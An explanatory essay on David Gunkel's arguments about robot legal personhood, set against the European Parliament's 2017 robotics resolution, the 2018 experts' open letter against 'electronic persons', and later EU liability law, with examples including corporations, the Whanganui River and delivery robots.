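# David Gunkel on electronic personhood and the European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution

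## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017, and what became of it

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, writes about the moral and legal standing of robots. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", a new legal status under which they would be responsible for the damage they cause. Experts opposed the idea in an open letter the next year. Gunkel has commented on both texts, and he rejects an assumption he finds in each, that everything must be either a person or a thing. He treats legal personhood as a status that law can create for a purpose.

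A legal person is any entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or bear duties. A natural person is a human legal person, and an artificial person is a non-human one, such as a corporation. A company can own a building, sign a contract and lose a lawsuit, and courts don't consider whether it has a mind. An electronic person would be another kind of artificial person. In EU documents, however, "legal person" often means only companies and other artificial persons.

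### The gap that Parliament saw

Under ordinary liability rules, someone who suffers harm usually has to trace it to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, opens with recitals in which members explained why they expected this to stop working. They defined autonomy as a robot's ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. They reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user (recital AB). Robots that learn from their own experience make the problem worse, because they will sometimes behave in ways that nobody could foresee (recital AI). Members concluded that the traditional rules would not identify who has to pay in such a case (recital AF).

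Suppose a care robot leaves the factory in good order, adapts to one household over two years, and then knocks down a visitor with a movement nobody programmed, breaking the visitor's hip. The manufacturer can say that the robot was sound when it was sold, and the owner can say that she never told it to do this, so a court looking for negligence may find none.

Europe's 1985 Product Liability Directive already covered some of these cases. It makes a producer pay for damage from a defective product without proof of negligence. Members thought it too narrow because, on their reading, it covered only manufacturing defects and required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them (recital AH). They saw a similar gap in contract law, where machines may come to choose their own counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude agreements (recital AG).

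The gap was smaller than these recitals suggest. The 1985 directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, which can cover bad design as well as manufacturing errors. More importantly, members accepted in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, or liable without fault, for what a robot does. If the law makes the owner of the care robot strictly liable, it no longer matters whether she could have foreseen the movement. The gap remains where national law still requires proof of fault, or where the victim cannot prove a defect. A legislature could close it by making a robot liable, but it could also extend strict liability among the people involved.

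### From the 2016 draft to the adopted text

The first version came from Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg and the rapporteur, who was responsible for drafting the committee's report. Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. She did not list the rights, but her plan for a compensation fund gives some idea of what she had in mind. The fund could make a robot much more like a company than a car. Besides compensating victims, it could serve "the interests of the robot" by taking in investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services.

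Delvaux's draft was also more direct about the legal status of robots. She called for rules on how a machine could itself be responsible, "partly or entirely", for its acts, and asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category for assigning them rights and duties. In the adopted recitals, the European Parliament still asked about a new category but dropped the list of existing ones and the reference to rights. It also asked for clarity on the liability of the "various actors" involved.

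The committee softened the wording on personhood through a compromise amendment adopted on 12 January 2017, according to *European Parliament*, a report from the bioethics news site Genethique. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which the committee sent to the full chamber, contains the new wording. It proposes creating the status "in the long run", making robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", and omits the earlier phrase about specific rights.

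This was a large retreat, but the remaining duty still brings some legal capacity with it, whether or not the drafters name it. An entity that has to pay compensation must be able to hold money, or have a fund held for it, and a victim must be able to bring a claim against it. The adopted text no longer contains any hint that the status exists for the robot's own benefit.

### Six options, and two limits

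Paragraph 59 is where the idea appears, and it is an instruction to study. When the Commission assesses the impact of a future law, it should consider the implications of "all possible legal solutions", of which the European Parliament named six:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as they do for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage;
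- (c) limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a compensation fund, or who joins with the others in buying insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee on sale and regular payments over the robot's lifetime;
- (e) a number in an EU register linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who contributes and how far the fund's liability for property damage extends;
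- (f) the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, with the possibility of applying it where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

Option (b) provides that the fund should "not only" guarantee compensation, but the text gives no second purpose. The committee had cut that purpose, which was Delvaux's list of investments, donations and payments to robots.

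A legislature could adopt options (a) to (e) without treating a robot as a person. Insurance, funds and registers already exist for cars, which are not legal persons. Only option (f) would change a robot's legal status, and it is the only one that Parliament put off to the long run. The annex is better evidence of Parliament's priorities than the option's place at the end of the list, because the committee's report had a seventh option, on collective claims by consumers, which the full chamber struck out. The annex sets out what Parliament wanted in the directive it was requesting: compulsory insurance, a supplementary fund, and a decision between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever is best able to minimise the risk. Its recommendations on liability do not include electronic personhood.

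Paragraph 56 also limits what the status could have done. In it, members noted that, "at least at the present stage", responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The paragraph reverses a principle in the 2016 draft. Delvaux had written that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, the lower other parties' responsibility should be, though she also made a robot's "teacher" more responsible the longer its education had lasted. In the adopted version, greater autonomy raises the trainer's responsibility, as longer training does, and no longer lowers anyone's.

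Under paragraph 52, whatever solution the EU chose should not restrict the type or extent of damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of damage to property. If the care robot broke the visitor's hip, her claim could not be reduced because a robot did it, though a future law could cap what she recovers for a broken laptop. That exception fits option (e), under which the register would display the limits on liability for property damage. Paragraph 52 also bears on the objection that an electronic person would shield the humans behind it, because the paragraph protects the amount of a personal injury claim without settling whose money pays it.

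### The vote and its legal force

Published accounts give different vote counts for the resolution. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its Legislative Observatory database, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and the German broadcaster DW also reported 396 to 123.

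The Polish edition of the European Parliament's official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), records the vote on the whole text as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The figure of 451 to 138 appears a few lines higher, beside recital AD, where members voted separately on whether to keep the qualification that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be "strictly" liable. The Observatory's summary seems to use the figure from the wrong line.

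The same minutes show that members were closely divided over electronic personhood itself. Two identical amendments, one from a group of more than 38 members and the other from the Eurosceptic EFDD group, would have deleted paragraph 59(f). They failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so fifteen members changing sides would have removed the idea from the resolution. Members were much more willing to raise the question in general terms, and voted 433 to 170 to keep the passage in recital AC on whether robots need a new legal category. They also voted separately to keep the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, so the resolution did not rule out holding a robot responsible later.

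The resolution was not legally binding. Normally only the Commission can introduce EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament request a proposal if a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, agree. With 751 seats, the threshold was 376, and the resolution received 396 votes. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described the text as a formal request for a legislative proposal. The Commission could refuse, as EU Reporter noted, but had to give its reasons. Even if the Commission had accepted the request in full, it would only have had to study electronic personhood, and any law would then have needed the agreement of Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council.

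### The Commission declines, and Parliament changes its mind

The first sign of reluctance came in the plenary debate. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a speaker replied to the request for legislation by pointing out that EU laws, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive, already applied to robots. The Commission published its response to the resolution in May 2017. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Commission announced work on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

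The Commission answered more fully on 25 April 2018, when it presented its AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018). The strategy proposed no legal status for robots. A staff paper published with it, *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), dealt with who should pay. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) was unhappy for a different reason. It wanted better law about producers, and in *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018) it regretted that the Commission had made no clear commitment to update its safety and liability rules.

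In November 2019, a Commission expert group on liability and new technologies concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies.

The Parliament elected in 2019 then took the same view, so electronic personhood lost the support of the only EU institution that had suggested it. On 20 October 2020, less than four years after the vote on paragraph 59(f), Parliament adopted another request under Article 225, this time for a civil liability regime for AI. It said that harm involving an AI system nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system, so legal personality was unnecessary. It asked instead for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance. In a separate resolution on intellectual property the same day, it called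 legal personality for AI inappropriate, partly because of its effect on the incentives of human creators.

### Who is liable under EU law now

No EU law makes a robot or an AI system a legal person. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on natural and artificial persons, chiefly the "providers" who develop AI systems and the "deployers" who use them. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025 and rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most duties on high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Authorities can fine companies that break the rules, but the Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

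In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have left fault-based claims to national law but made them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and members of Parliament to agree on it, and it did so later that year.

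That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, as the main EU law on compensation for harm from AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026; the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Several of its provisions address the complaints made in 2017. Software now counts as a product even without a robot body, whereas the 2017 resolution had asked for a definition of smart robots that required at least a minor physical support. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under their control. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown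 that the defect or link is likely.

This is a real improvement for the visitor with the broken hip, who can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence and may not have to explain how the robot learned the movement. But part of the old gap remains, because she still needs a defect, proved or presumed. The manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control, unless her country has excluded that defence. If the defence succeeds, or if the robot was not defective, she has to rely on national law, and in many cases has to find a human at fault.

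## The open letter against electronic persons, and Gunkel's reading of both sides

The experts who signed the 2018 open letter thought Parliament had exaggerated how hard it would be to find a human to hold liable. Nathalie Nevejans, who started the letter, was a law lecturer at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre. The year before, she had published a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she explained that the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, which might include legal personality for autonomous robots, and that she had written the letter "to fight against this drift".

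### Who signed

The letter is dated 5 April 2018, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). Its addressees included Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). On 11 April, Delcker (2018) counted 156 signatories from 14 European countries in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, published in Politico. People could keep signing through a website, so later writers give higher figures: 220 when UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduced the text, 257 by 8 June according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), and 285 in Alexander, Simon and Pinard's *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

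Several signatories were prominent roboticists, among them Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Lawyers, ethicists, health professionals, company heads and politicians also signed, as did some organisations. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, signed through its president.

### Overrated robots and provable liability

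The signatories wanted EU rules that would encourage the robotics industry and put the protection of users and third parties first. They objected to paragraph 59(f) because they thought it rested on the false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage done by autonomous, self-learning robots. They blamed this partly on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", in the English wording quoted by the technology site Gizmodo, and partly on a superficial understanding of unpredictability and machine learning, as well as science fiction and sensational press announcements. Speaking to Delcker, Sharkey worried that lawmakers believed what they saw of Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had become a Saudi citizen and opened the Munich Security Conference.

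The letter's argument on liability is thin, with no example of a successful claim over a learning robot and no citation of a liability rule. It also restates Parliament's position loosely. Members had written that traditional rules would not identify who has to pay when a robot decides for itself, not that liability was impossible to prove, and they had accepted strict liability as a possible answer. Delcker reported the signatories as arguing that existing civil law was sufficient, but their letter does not go that far and asks the EU for a new framework.

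Others argued the letter's case better than its signatories did. Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher who had not signed, pointed out to Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, but nobody holds it legally responsible. Her argument has the advantage of not depending on how capable robots are, since the signatories' remarks about capabilities are now dated. Alexander and colleagues describe today's AI systems as more autonomous and more unpredictable than ever. Yet they too doubt that making such systems legal persons would do much to close the liability gap, so this part of the letter's conclusion has held up better than its technical premise.

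Nevejans and Sharkey both told Delcker that electronic personhood would let manufacturers escape responsibility. That became the best-known objection to the idea, but it does not appear in the letter.

### Natural person, company, trust

In most of their legal argument, the signatories reject three existing models on which a legislature might base a robot's status.

The open letter said that a robot whose legal status followed the model of a natural person would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. It said this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, but did not explain where the contradiction lies. The signatory who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post, after a seminar at Utrecht University, guessed that there were two reasons, that robots do not share the history and philosophy behind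 human rights and that their rights might restrict those of natural persons. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was circular, because it amounts to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that rights can conflict whoever holds them.

Hughes is right that a step is missing. A bigger weakness is that Parliament was not proposing this model. The adopted text had dropped Delvaux's mention of natural persons, and she told Delcker that the idea was not about giving robots human rights.

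The signatories reject the company as a model because a company has humans behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot, they say, has none. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about liability, which requires a manufacturer, owner or operator close enough to the robot for a court to hold responsible. The signatories could reply that building or owning a robot is different from acting on its behalf, as a director does for a company. That is true, but a legislature creating electronic persons could require each one to have a human representative. Delvaux seems to have expected something similar, since she told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it.

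Alexander and colleagues, who want the law to recognise some future AI systems as persons, make a more careful version of the objection. They describe a corporation as a bundle of rights and duties among people who already exist. If someone set up a company around a robot, the company would be a person and the robot would still be an object. They concede that this might not matter if the aim were only to supply a defendant for damages claims, which is roughly what Parliament wanted.

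The signatories also rejected the trust, an arrangement from English law in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. They called it extremely complex, and argued that it would not settle who is liable and would still need a human trustee, ultimately responsible for the robot. This last objection is puzzling because they had rejected the company model on the grounds that there is no human behind the robot. The two objections are consistent only if an electronic person is meant to do without humans altogether, but Parliament had said in paragraph 56 of the resolution that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

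Even if all three objections succeed, they apply only to existing legal models. The signatories nevertheless concluded that legal personality was inappropriate for a robot under any model. In recital AC, members of Parliament had raised the possibility of a new category with its own features, and the letter contains no argument against one. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute thought the robots of 2018 were almost certainly too simple for personhood, but he told Gizmodo that robots and intelligent machines would probably need a different form of it, with different rights and responsibilities.

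### The premise Gunkel finds on both sides

Gunkel's *Robot Rights* came out in November 2018, seven months after the letter. In it he asks whether robots can and should have any claim to moral and legal standing, and finds none of the existing answers satisfactory. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who had drafted Parliament's report, wrote one of the publisher's endorsements. She contrasted the report, which "only considered legal consequences", with Gunkel's account of how robots affect social relationships.

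Gunkel mentioned Parliament's proposal and the "considerable resistance" to it in *The Other Question*, the abstract of a lecture at Utrecht posted in January 2019. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, an essay for The MIT Press Reader, he discussed the resolution and the open letter together and argued that what they have in common matters more than what divides them. Both, he wrote, assume that everything in the world is either a person or property, so they disagree only about which category robots belong in. Lawyers trace this distinction to Roman law, in which persons hold rights and things are what persons own or use. Gunkel called it "arguably arbitrary, culturally specific, and often inattentive to significant differences".

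The essay contains little support for this, but Gunkel's published debate with Jordan Wales of Hillsdale College contains more. *Debate* (Gunkel and Wales, 2021) traces the usual idea of a natural person to European and Christian thought in a note. Boethius, in the sixth century, defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature, and Locke defined one as a thinking being with reason and reflection. In some African traditions, such as Ubuntu, personhood is a standing that people achieve within a community rather than one they have by birth.

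This is good evidence that cultures disagree about what makes a person. It is weaker evidence against the division between persons and things, since a community could require people to earn personhood and still treat everything else as things.

Legal history helps Gunkel more. Roman slaves were property, but Alexander and colleagues describe how they came to buy property and run businesses for their owners, although under early Roman law nobody could sue them. In Canada, women could vote in federal elections from 1918 but did not count as persons eligible for the Senate until a court ruling in 1929. The law has changed who counts as a person, and it has treated some people as both persons and things at the same time. Alexander and colleagues, however, see such mixed statuses as a source of confusion that legal systems then had to repair. They would rather keep the two categories and move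 some AI systems from one to the other.

The resolution is a poor example of this premise. Delvaux's draft listed animals separately from objects, and the adopted recital still raised the question of whether robots need a category of their own. Members may have chosen the word "person" in paragraph 59(f) for want of a better one, but they had not assumed that only two categories exist.

The letter is a better example, but not for the reason Gunkel gives. In the 2020 essay and the notes to the 2021 debate, he says the signatories asserted that robots are "nothing more than tools", however autonomous or intelligent they appear. They did not write this, and the letter as UP' Magazine printed it does not contain the word "tool". The word comes up in the resolution, where members wrote that autonomy makes a robot less like a simple tool.

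Like Gunkel, others have attributed stronger claims to the letter than its text contains. In a Euronews article, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, Cuddy (2018) quoted the letter as calling the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Alexander and colleagues associate the letter with a 2017 report by COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, which describes calling machines persons as "highly counter-intuitive" because they lack free will, self-awareness and moral agency. Neither passage is in the version of the letter that UP' Magazine printed. Hughes, too, thought that the letter's language ruled out rights for any future robot. The Utrecht signatory signed for a milder reason, that members should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after more thorough study.

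This misquotation affects Gunkel's argument because it is his only direct evidence that the signatories divide the world into persons and property. Without it, he has to infer the premise from what they left out. They compared robots with the existing models, found that none fitted, and left robots as things, which is how the law already classed them. The inference is fair about the text, though not about all 285 people who signed it. Other opponents of AI personhood state the premise openly. *Tool or Colleague?*, a later essay on the site nonsite.org, endorses the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that nobody can treat something as both, and insists that "a decision has to be made".

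### Robot rights and human rights

Another point in Gunkel's essay is relevant to the letter's natural-person argument. He calls it a common mistake to assume that "robot rights" must mean human rights. Different kinds of entity can have different rights, so a legislature can consider a single right without granting the rest. His example is a proposal by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan to give domestic robots like Alexa a right to privacy, to protect the family's data. Granting that right would not require giving Alexa the vote. *Robot Rights* made a related point earlier, quoted in Devlin's review, *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*: debating the rights of robots "does not necessarily take anything away from human beings".

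Gunkel does not say that the letter makes this mistake. In the essay he finds it in the popular press, academic writing and policy debates, without saying who makes it. When he reaches the letter a few paragraphs later, he criticises it only for the division into persons and property. The Utrecht abstract and the notes to the 2021 debate don't link the mistake to the letter either.

That criticism would not have been entirely fair, because the signatories claimed only that the natural-person model would give a robot human rights. They dealt with companies and trusts separately. Cuddy's headline is a much clearer example of the mistake.

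Still, the point shows that the natural-person argument counts only against giving robots the whole set of human rights, not against a status that consists of a duty to pay damages and whatever legal capacities that duty requires. Alexander and colleagues would object that some rights cannot be granted separately. The law treats freedom from slavery as a right that no legislature may take away, and reserves rights of that kind for natural persons, whereas it can withdraw what it grants to corporations. If people came to want such protection for a robot, a limited status would not provide it, but the robot could pay damages without it.

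### What the resolution was for

Some of Gunkel's other errors are harmless. In the 2020 essay he attributes the resolution to the European Commission, although he had correctly named Parliament the year before. This obscures the fact that the letter was addressed to the Commission, which never took up the idea, but his reading of the two texts does not depend on which institution wrote the resolution. In their reference list, Gunkel and Wales date the open letter to 2016, before the resolution existed, and cite Delvaux's draft rather than the adopted text, though they correctly add in a note that the proposal "was not adopted as originally written".

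He also describes the signatories as more than 250 scientists, engineers and AI professionals. The number was right by June 2018, but the description leaves out the lawyers, including Nevejans, and makes the letter look like a technical judgment about what robots are, when much of it is an argument about which legal status could fit them.

He makes a more serious error about the resolution's purpose. According to the essay, the resolution recommended giving robots a degree of legal personality, with the aim of "social inclusion and legal integration". Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the idea, and the only purpose given in paragraph 59(f) is to make good any damage. Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018), a contribution to a debate on robot rights, had already described electronic personality as developed from and centred on liability considerations. Even Delvaux's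 draft, which included a fund serving the robot's interests, did not present the status as a way of including robots in society.

Parliament wanted to make sure that victims were paid, but Gunkel takes its aim to be including robots in society. If that had been the aim, Parliament would have had to decide whether a robot is someone or something, and Gunkel could reasonably have said that the whole dispute was about persons and property. But Parliament could get victims paid through compulsory insurance or a compensation fund without deciding what a robot is, so the distinction between persons and things matters much less to the dispute than he suggests. The mistake also weakens his case, because a status designed to get victims paid illustrates his view that the law can create persons for a purpose better than social inclusion does.

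## Legal personhood as a tool: the corporation, the river and the delivery robot

Gunkel's view that the law can create persons for a purpose depends on the distinction between natural and artificial persons. Philosophers usually say that a human being is a person because of some capacity, such as reason, self-awareness or consciousness. A company needs none of these capacities to be a person, because legal recognition is enough.

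Gunkel gives each kind of person a chapter in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), the last book of a trilogy on the standing of machines. Shimizu (2025), *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か*, a Japanese review essay on whether robots are persons, things or something else, details his criticism of the search for capacities. Philosophers don't agree on which capacity matters, and even if they did, they would have no sure way of detecting it in another being. Somebody also has to decide who qualifies, and the people with that power have often excluded others, such as women and slaves. A legislature can create an artificial person without looking for any such capacity. Smith (2023), in a review that shares the book's title, writes that what counts here is "recognition by governing authority".

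### Can and should

Gunkel therefore separates the question of whether robots can have rights from the question of whether they should. He takes the distinction from David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". In Sentience Institute's podcast interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he said the first question is easy: "All you have to do is make a law that says robots have rights." The same reasoning applies to legal personhood. The second question is hard, and he thinks people usually start in the wrong place, by asking what the robot feels. In an earlier interview with Ben Byford, *Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (2020), he proposed asking "Why do we need this?" instead. In his view, even a machine without feelings might need rights because of how it affects the people and legal systems around it.

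The legal theorist Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), calls the belief that a legislature can make virtually anything a legal person the "Anything-Goes View". He rejected it in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of a 2019 book. He argued that claim-rights, which put someone else under a duty, can belong only to things of ultimate value and to certain human groups, which qualify because they are shared projects of human beings. On this view, religious idols and bodies of water cannot be legal persons, whatever a parliament or court declares.

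If Kurki is right, a law giving rights to a robot might fail in the same way. But his argument is about rights, and paragraph 59(f) of the European Parliament's resolution was about a duty to pay for damage. Kurki requires a degree of agency for legal responsibility, which an autonomous robot is more likely to have than a river. Gunkel's easy answer is therefore more defensible for electronic persons, as Parliament imagined them, than for robot rights in general.

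### The corporation

Gunkel's first example of a legal person created for a purpose is the corporation. He told the Sentience Institute that the law moved the corporation from the category of things to the category of persons "because we wanted to be able to sue it".

Allowing corporations to be sued was only one of several purposes of legal personhood, and the others are at least as old. The Roman jurist Gaius wrote that an authorised association could have common property, a common treasury and a representative to act for it. Ulpian, also a Roman jurist, added that the members don't owe what the association owes. In 1765 William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* listed a corporation's powers to sue and be sued, own land, use a common seal, make by-laws and outlive its members.

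Before a town or guild became a corporation, it was a group of people, and nobody owned it. A robot is a thing that already has an owner. A legislature that made it a person would have to decide whether the owner could still sell it or switch it off, and the history of corporations offers little help with that decision.

English law also shows that a legislature can allow lawsuits without creating a legal person. In 1826 the UK Parliament let joint-stock banks sue and be sued in the name of one of their officers, although the banks were not corporations.

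The corporation still supports much of Gunkel's argument. Lawmakers gave corporations legal status because it was useful, without first asking whether a guild or a bank could think. Gunkel also considers the corporation a better model for AI than the animal, because corporations and AI systems are both made by people and can both be spread over many places at once. According to Shimizu, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, whom Gunkel discusses in the book, has argued that an AI system could already control a limited liability company in some jurisdictions. By that argument, a robot could get some of the benefits of personhood through existing company law.

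But a legal status created for one purpose can later gain other rights. As Kurki notes, American corporations also hold some constitutional rights, which they did not need in order to be sued. Anyone who proposes electronic personhood as a means of compensation has to explain what would stop courts from adding rights to that status.

### The Whanganui River

The river example is older than the debate about robots' liability. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, legal theorists who argue for AI personhood tend to cite either corporations or Christopher Stone's 1972 article on legal rights for trees and rivers, and Stone relied on the corporation as a precedent. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament gave these theorists a real case when it made the Whanganui River a legal person, Te Awa Tupua, as part of a settlement with the Māori of the region.

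The river became a legal person without anyone having to show that it feels anything. Gunkel told Byford that damming a river raises questions about the effects on the ecosystem and on the people who depend on it, not about what the river will feel. He expects robots to be more like rivers in this respect than like animals, whose rights people usually defend by pointing to their suffering.

His account of why the river became a person is less reliable. He said that the tribe did not necessarily think of the river as a person, but saw personhood as "the only way to get legal protections for that piece of property". However, environmental law can protect a river without making it a person. The difficulty was ownership. Alexander and colleagues explain that in Māori belief the Whanganui is a living being that no one can own, while New Zealand law needed some structure through which Māori could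 protect it. Personhood provided that structure without making anyone the river's owner. The act transferred the Crown's part of the riverbed to the river itself, and bodies made up of Māori and government representatives look after the river's interests, much as a board does for a company.

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes the river as having rights and duties similar to those of "the tribe that owns it", but the act was meant to avoid such ownership.

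The river case therefore supports Gunkel's claim that a legal person need not be conscious, but it does not show that beliefs about an entity's nature are irrelevant. The act calls the river a living whole, and that belief was one reason for choosing personhood over a trust or a regulation. The case also answers the open letter's complaint that a robot, unlike a company, has no humans behind it, because a river naturally has none either and the legislature appointed some.

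The river is a poor model for robot liability because its legal status mainly protects it from people, whereas electronic personhood would be meant to compensate people harmed by robots.

The description of legal personhood as a flexible instrument fits Gunkel's view, but he doesn't use those words in the two interviews. His host at the Sentience Institute, Michael Dello-Iacovo, compared the river with robots and suggested that rights for robots could be "an instrumental tool". Gunkel agreed and called rights "just a tool we have", but he was speaking of rights and had just denied that his example involved personhood. In the book he quotes the legal theorist Ngaire Naffine, who describes the legal person as a formal and neutral device. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* calls legal personhood "elastic".

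### The delivery robot and Hohfeld's incidents

In reply to Dello-Iacovo, Gunkel gave the example of the delivery robot, a small wheeled machine that carries food and parcels along the pavement. He said that twelve American states had given such robots the rights of pedestrians, so that everyone would know who may use a crossing and who must give way. Shimizu reports that the book cites a 2020 Pennsylvania law that classes them as pedestrians. Gunkel insists that these laws do not determine whether a robot is a person.

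To explain how that is possible, he uses the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who complained in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. Hohfeld separated four of them, now called Hohfeld's incidents. Schröder (2021), in *Robots and Rights*, applies them to a person's zone of privacy, but they work just as well at a street crossing:

- A privilege is the absence of a duty to refrain from something. The robot may travel on the pavement, and a car may not.
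- A claim puts someone else under a duty. Drivers must stop for the robot at a crossing as they would for someone on foot.
- A power is the ability to change legal rights and duties, as a creditor does by cancelling a debt. The robot gets no power from being classed as a pedestrian. The company that runs it makes the contract with the customer.
- An immunity protects its holder from having someone else change their rights. If a state barred its cities from banning delivery robots, that would be an immunity.

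A privilege, unlike a claim, puts no one else under a duty. In an example from Kurki, Jane may look into her neighbour's garden, but the neighbour may put up a tall fence and block her view. Similarly, a robot with only a privilege could enter the crossing, but drivers would not have to let it pass.

It is less clear that the robot holds the claim. Kurki describes two main theories of what it means to have a right. On the will theory, the right belongs to whoever can enforce or waive the other party's duty, which here is the company. On the interest theory, it belongs to whoever benefits from the duty, and Gunkel himself says that current technologies have no interests. On both theories, then, the right belongs to the company, and perhaps its customers. Lawmakers may have written the right into the definition of the machine simply because there is no driver to give it to. If so, the laws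 call robots pedestrians for convenience and don't show that robots have rights.

Gunkel's claim that the laws leave personhood undecided also depends on what a legal person is. In one of the versions of the traditional view that Kurki sets out, any entity with a legal right or duty is a legal person. If the delivery robot really has a pedestrian's rights, it would be a legal person under this version, and Gunkel's claim would be wrong.

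Kurki's own theory suits him better. Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of elements, including protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property and go to court, freedom from being owned, and legal responsibility. An entity can have a few rights without being a person. A delivery robot may use the pavement, but it cannot own anything or sue, and a company owns it, so on this theory it is far from being a person.

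Gunkel's most practical example, the delivery robot, supports his claim that robot rights need not be human rights, but it weakens the case for making a robot a legal person. If a legislature can grant a single right to solve a single problem, it can impose duties the same way, without granting personhood. Florida's statute gives delivery robots a pedestrian's rights and duties, requires them to yield to human pedestrians, and requires the companies that operate them to carry at least $100,000 in liability insurance. This insurance requirement is close to the compulsory insurance in the European Parliament's first option, and Florida imposed it without creating an electronic person.

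### Wales on what makes someone a person

In his debate with Gunkel, Jordan Wales accepts that some uses of the word "person" refer to a status that others confer, such as legal personhood. He is concerned with natural and moral personhood, which he thinks people recognise rather than confer. Gunkel and Wales therefore disagree less about corporations than about whether anything outside society's decisions makes someone a person.

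Wales thinks that being a person involves an inner life and is most fully expressed in a relationship in which each person takes in something of the other's thoughts and feelings. He expects AI systems built with present techniques to be "apparent but unreal persons", whose behaviour suggests an inner life they do not have. He compares the situation to an Imax planetarium, where a spectator who didn't know better could reasonably but wrongly believe that she was looking at the night sky.

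Wales also answers a problem Gunkel raises in the book. Infants and people in a coma lack some of the capacities that philosophers list as marks of personhood, so a test based on capacities seems to exclude them. Following the philosopher Robert Spaemann, Wales ties personhood to membership of a kind whose mature members ordinarily have these capacities, so a baby qualifies even though it can't yet reason. An AI system without consciousness does not qualify, however well it talks, and Wales doubts that a machine could ever be conscious.

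This does not count against a limited legal status. Nobody thinks a company has an inner life, and a legislature could create an electronic person on the same terms. Wales would probably worry about the social effects of such a step. He fears that companions designed entirely around their users will encourage self-centredness and damage people's ability to relate to one another, and calling them persons could make that worse.

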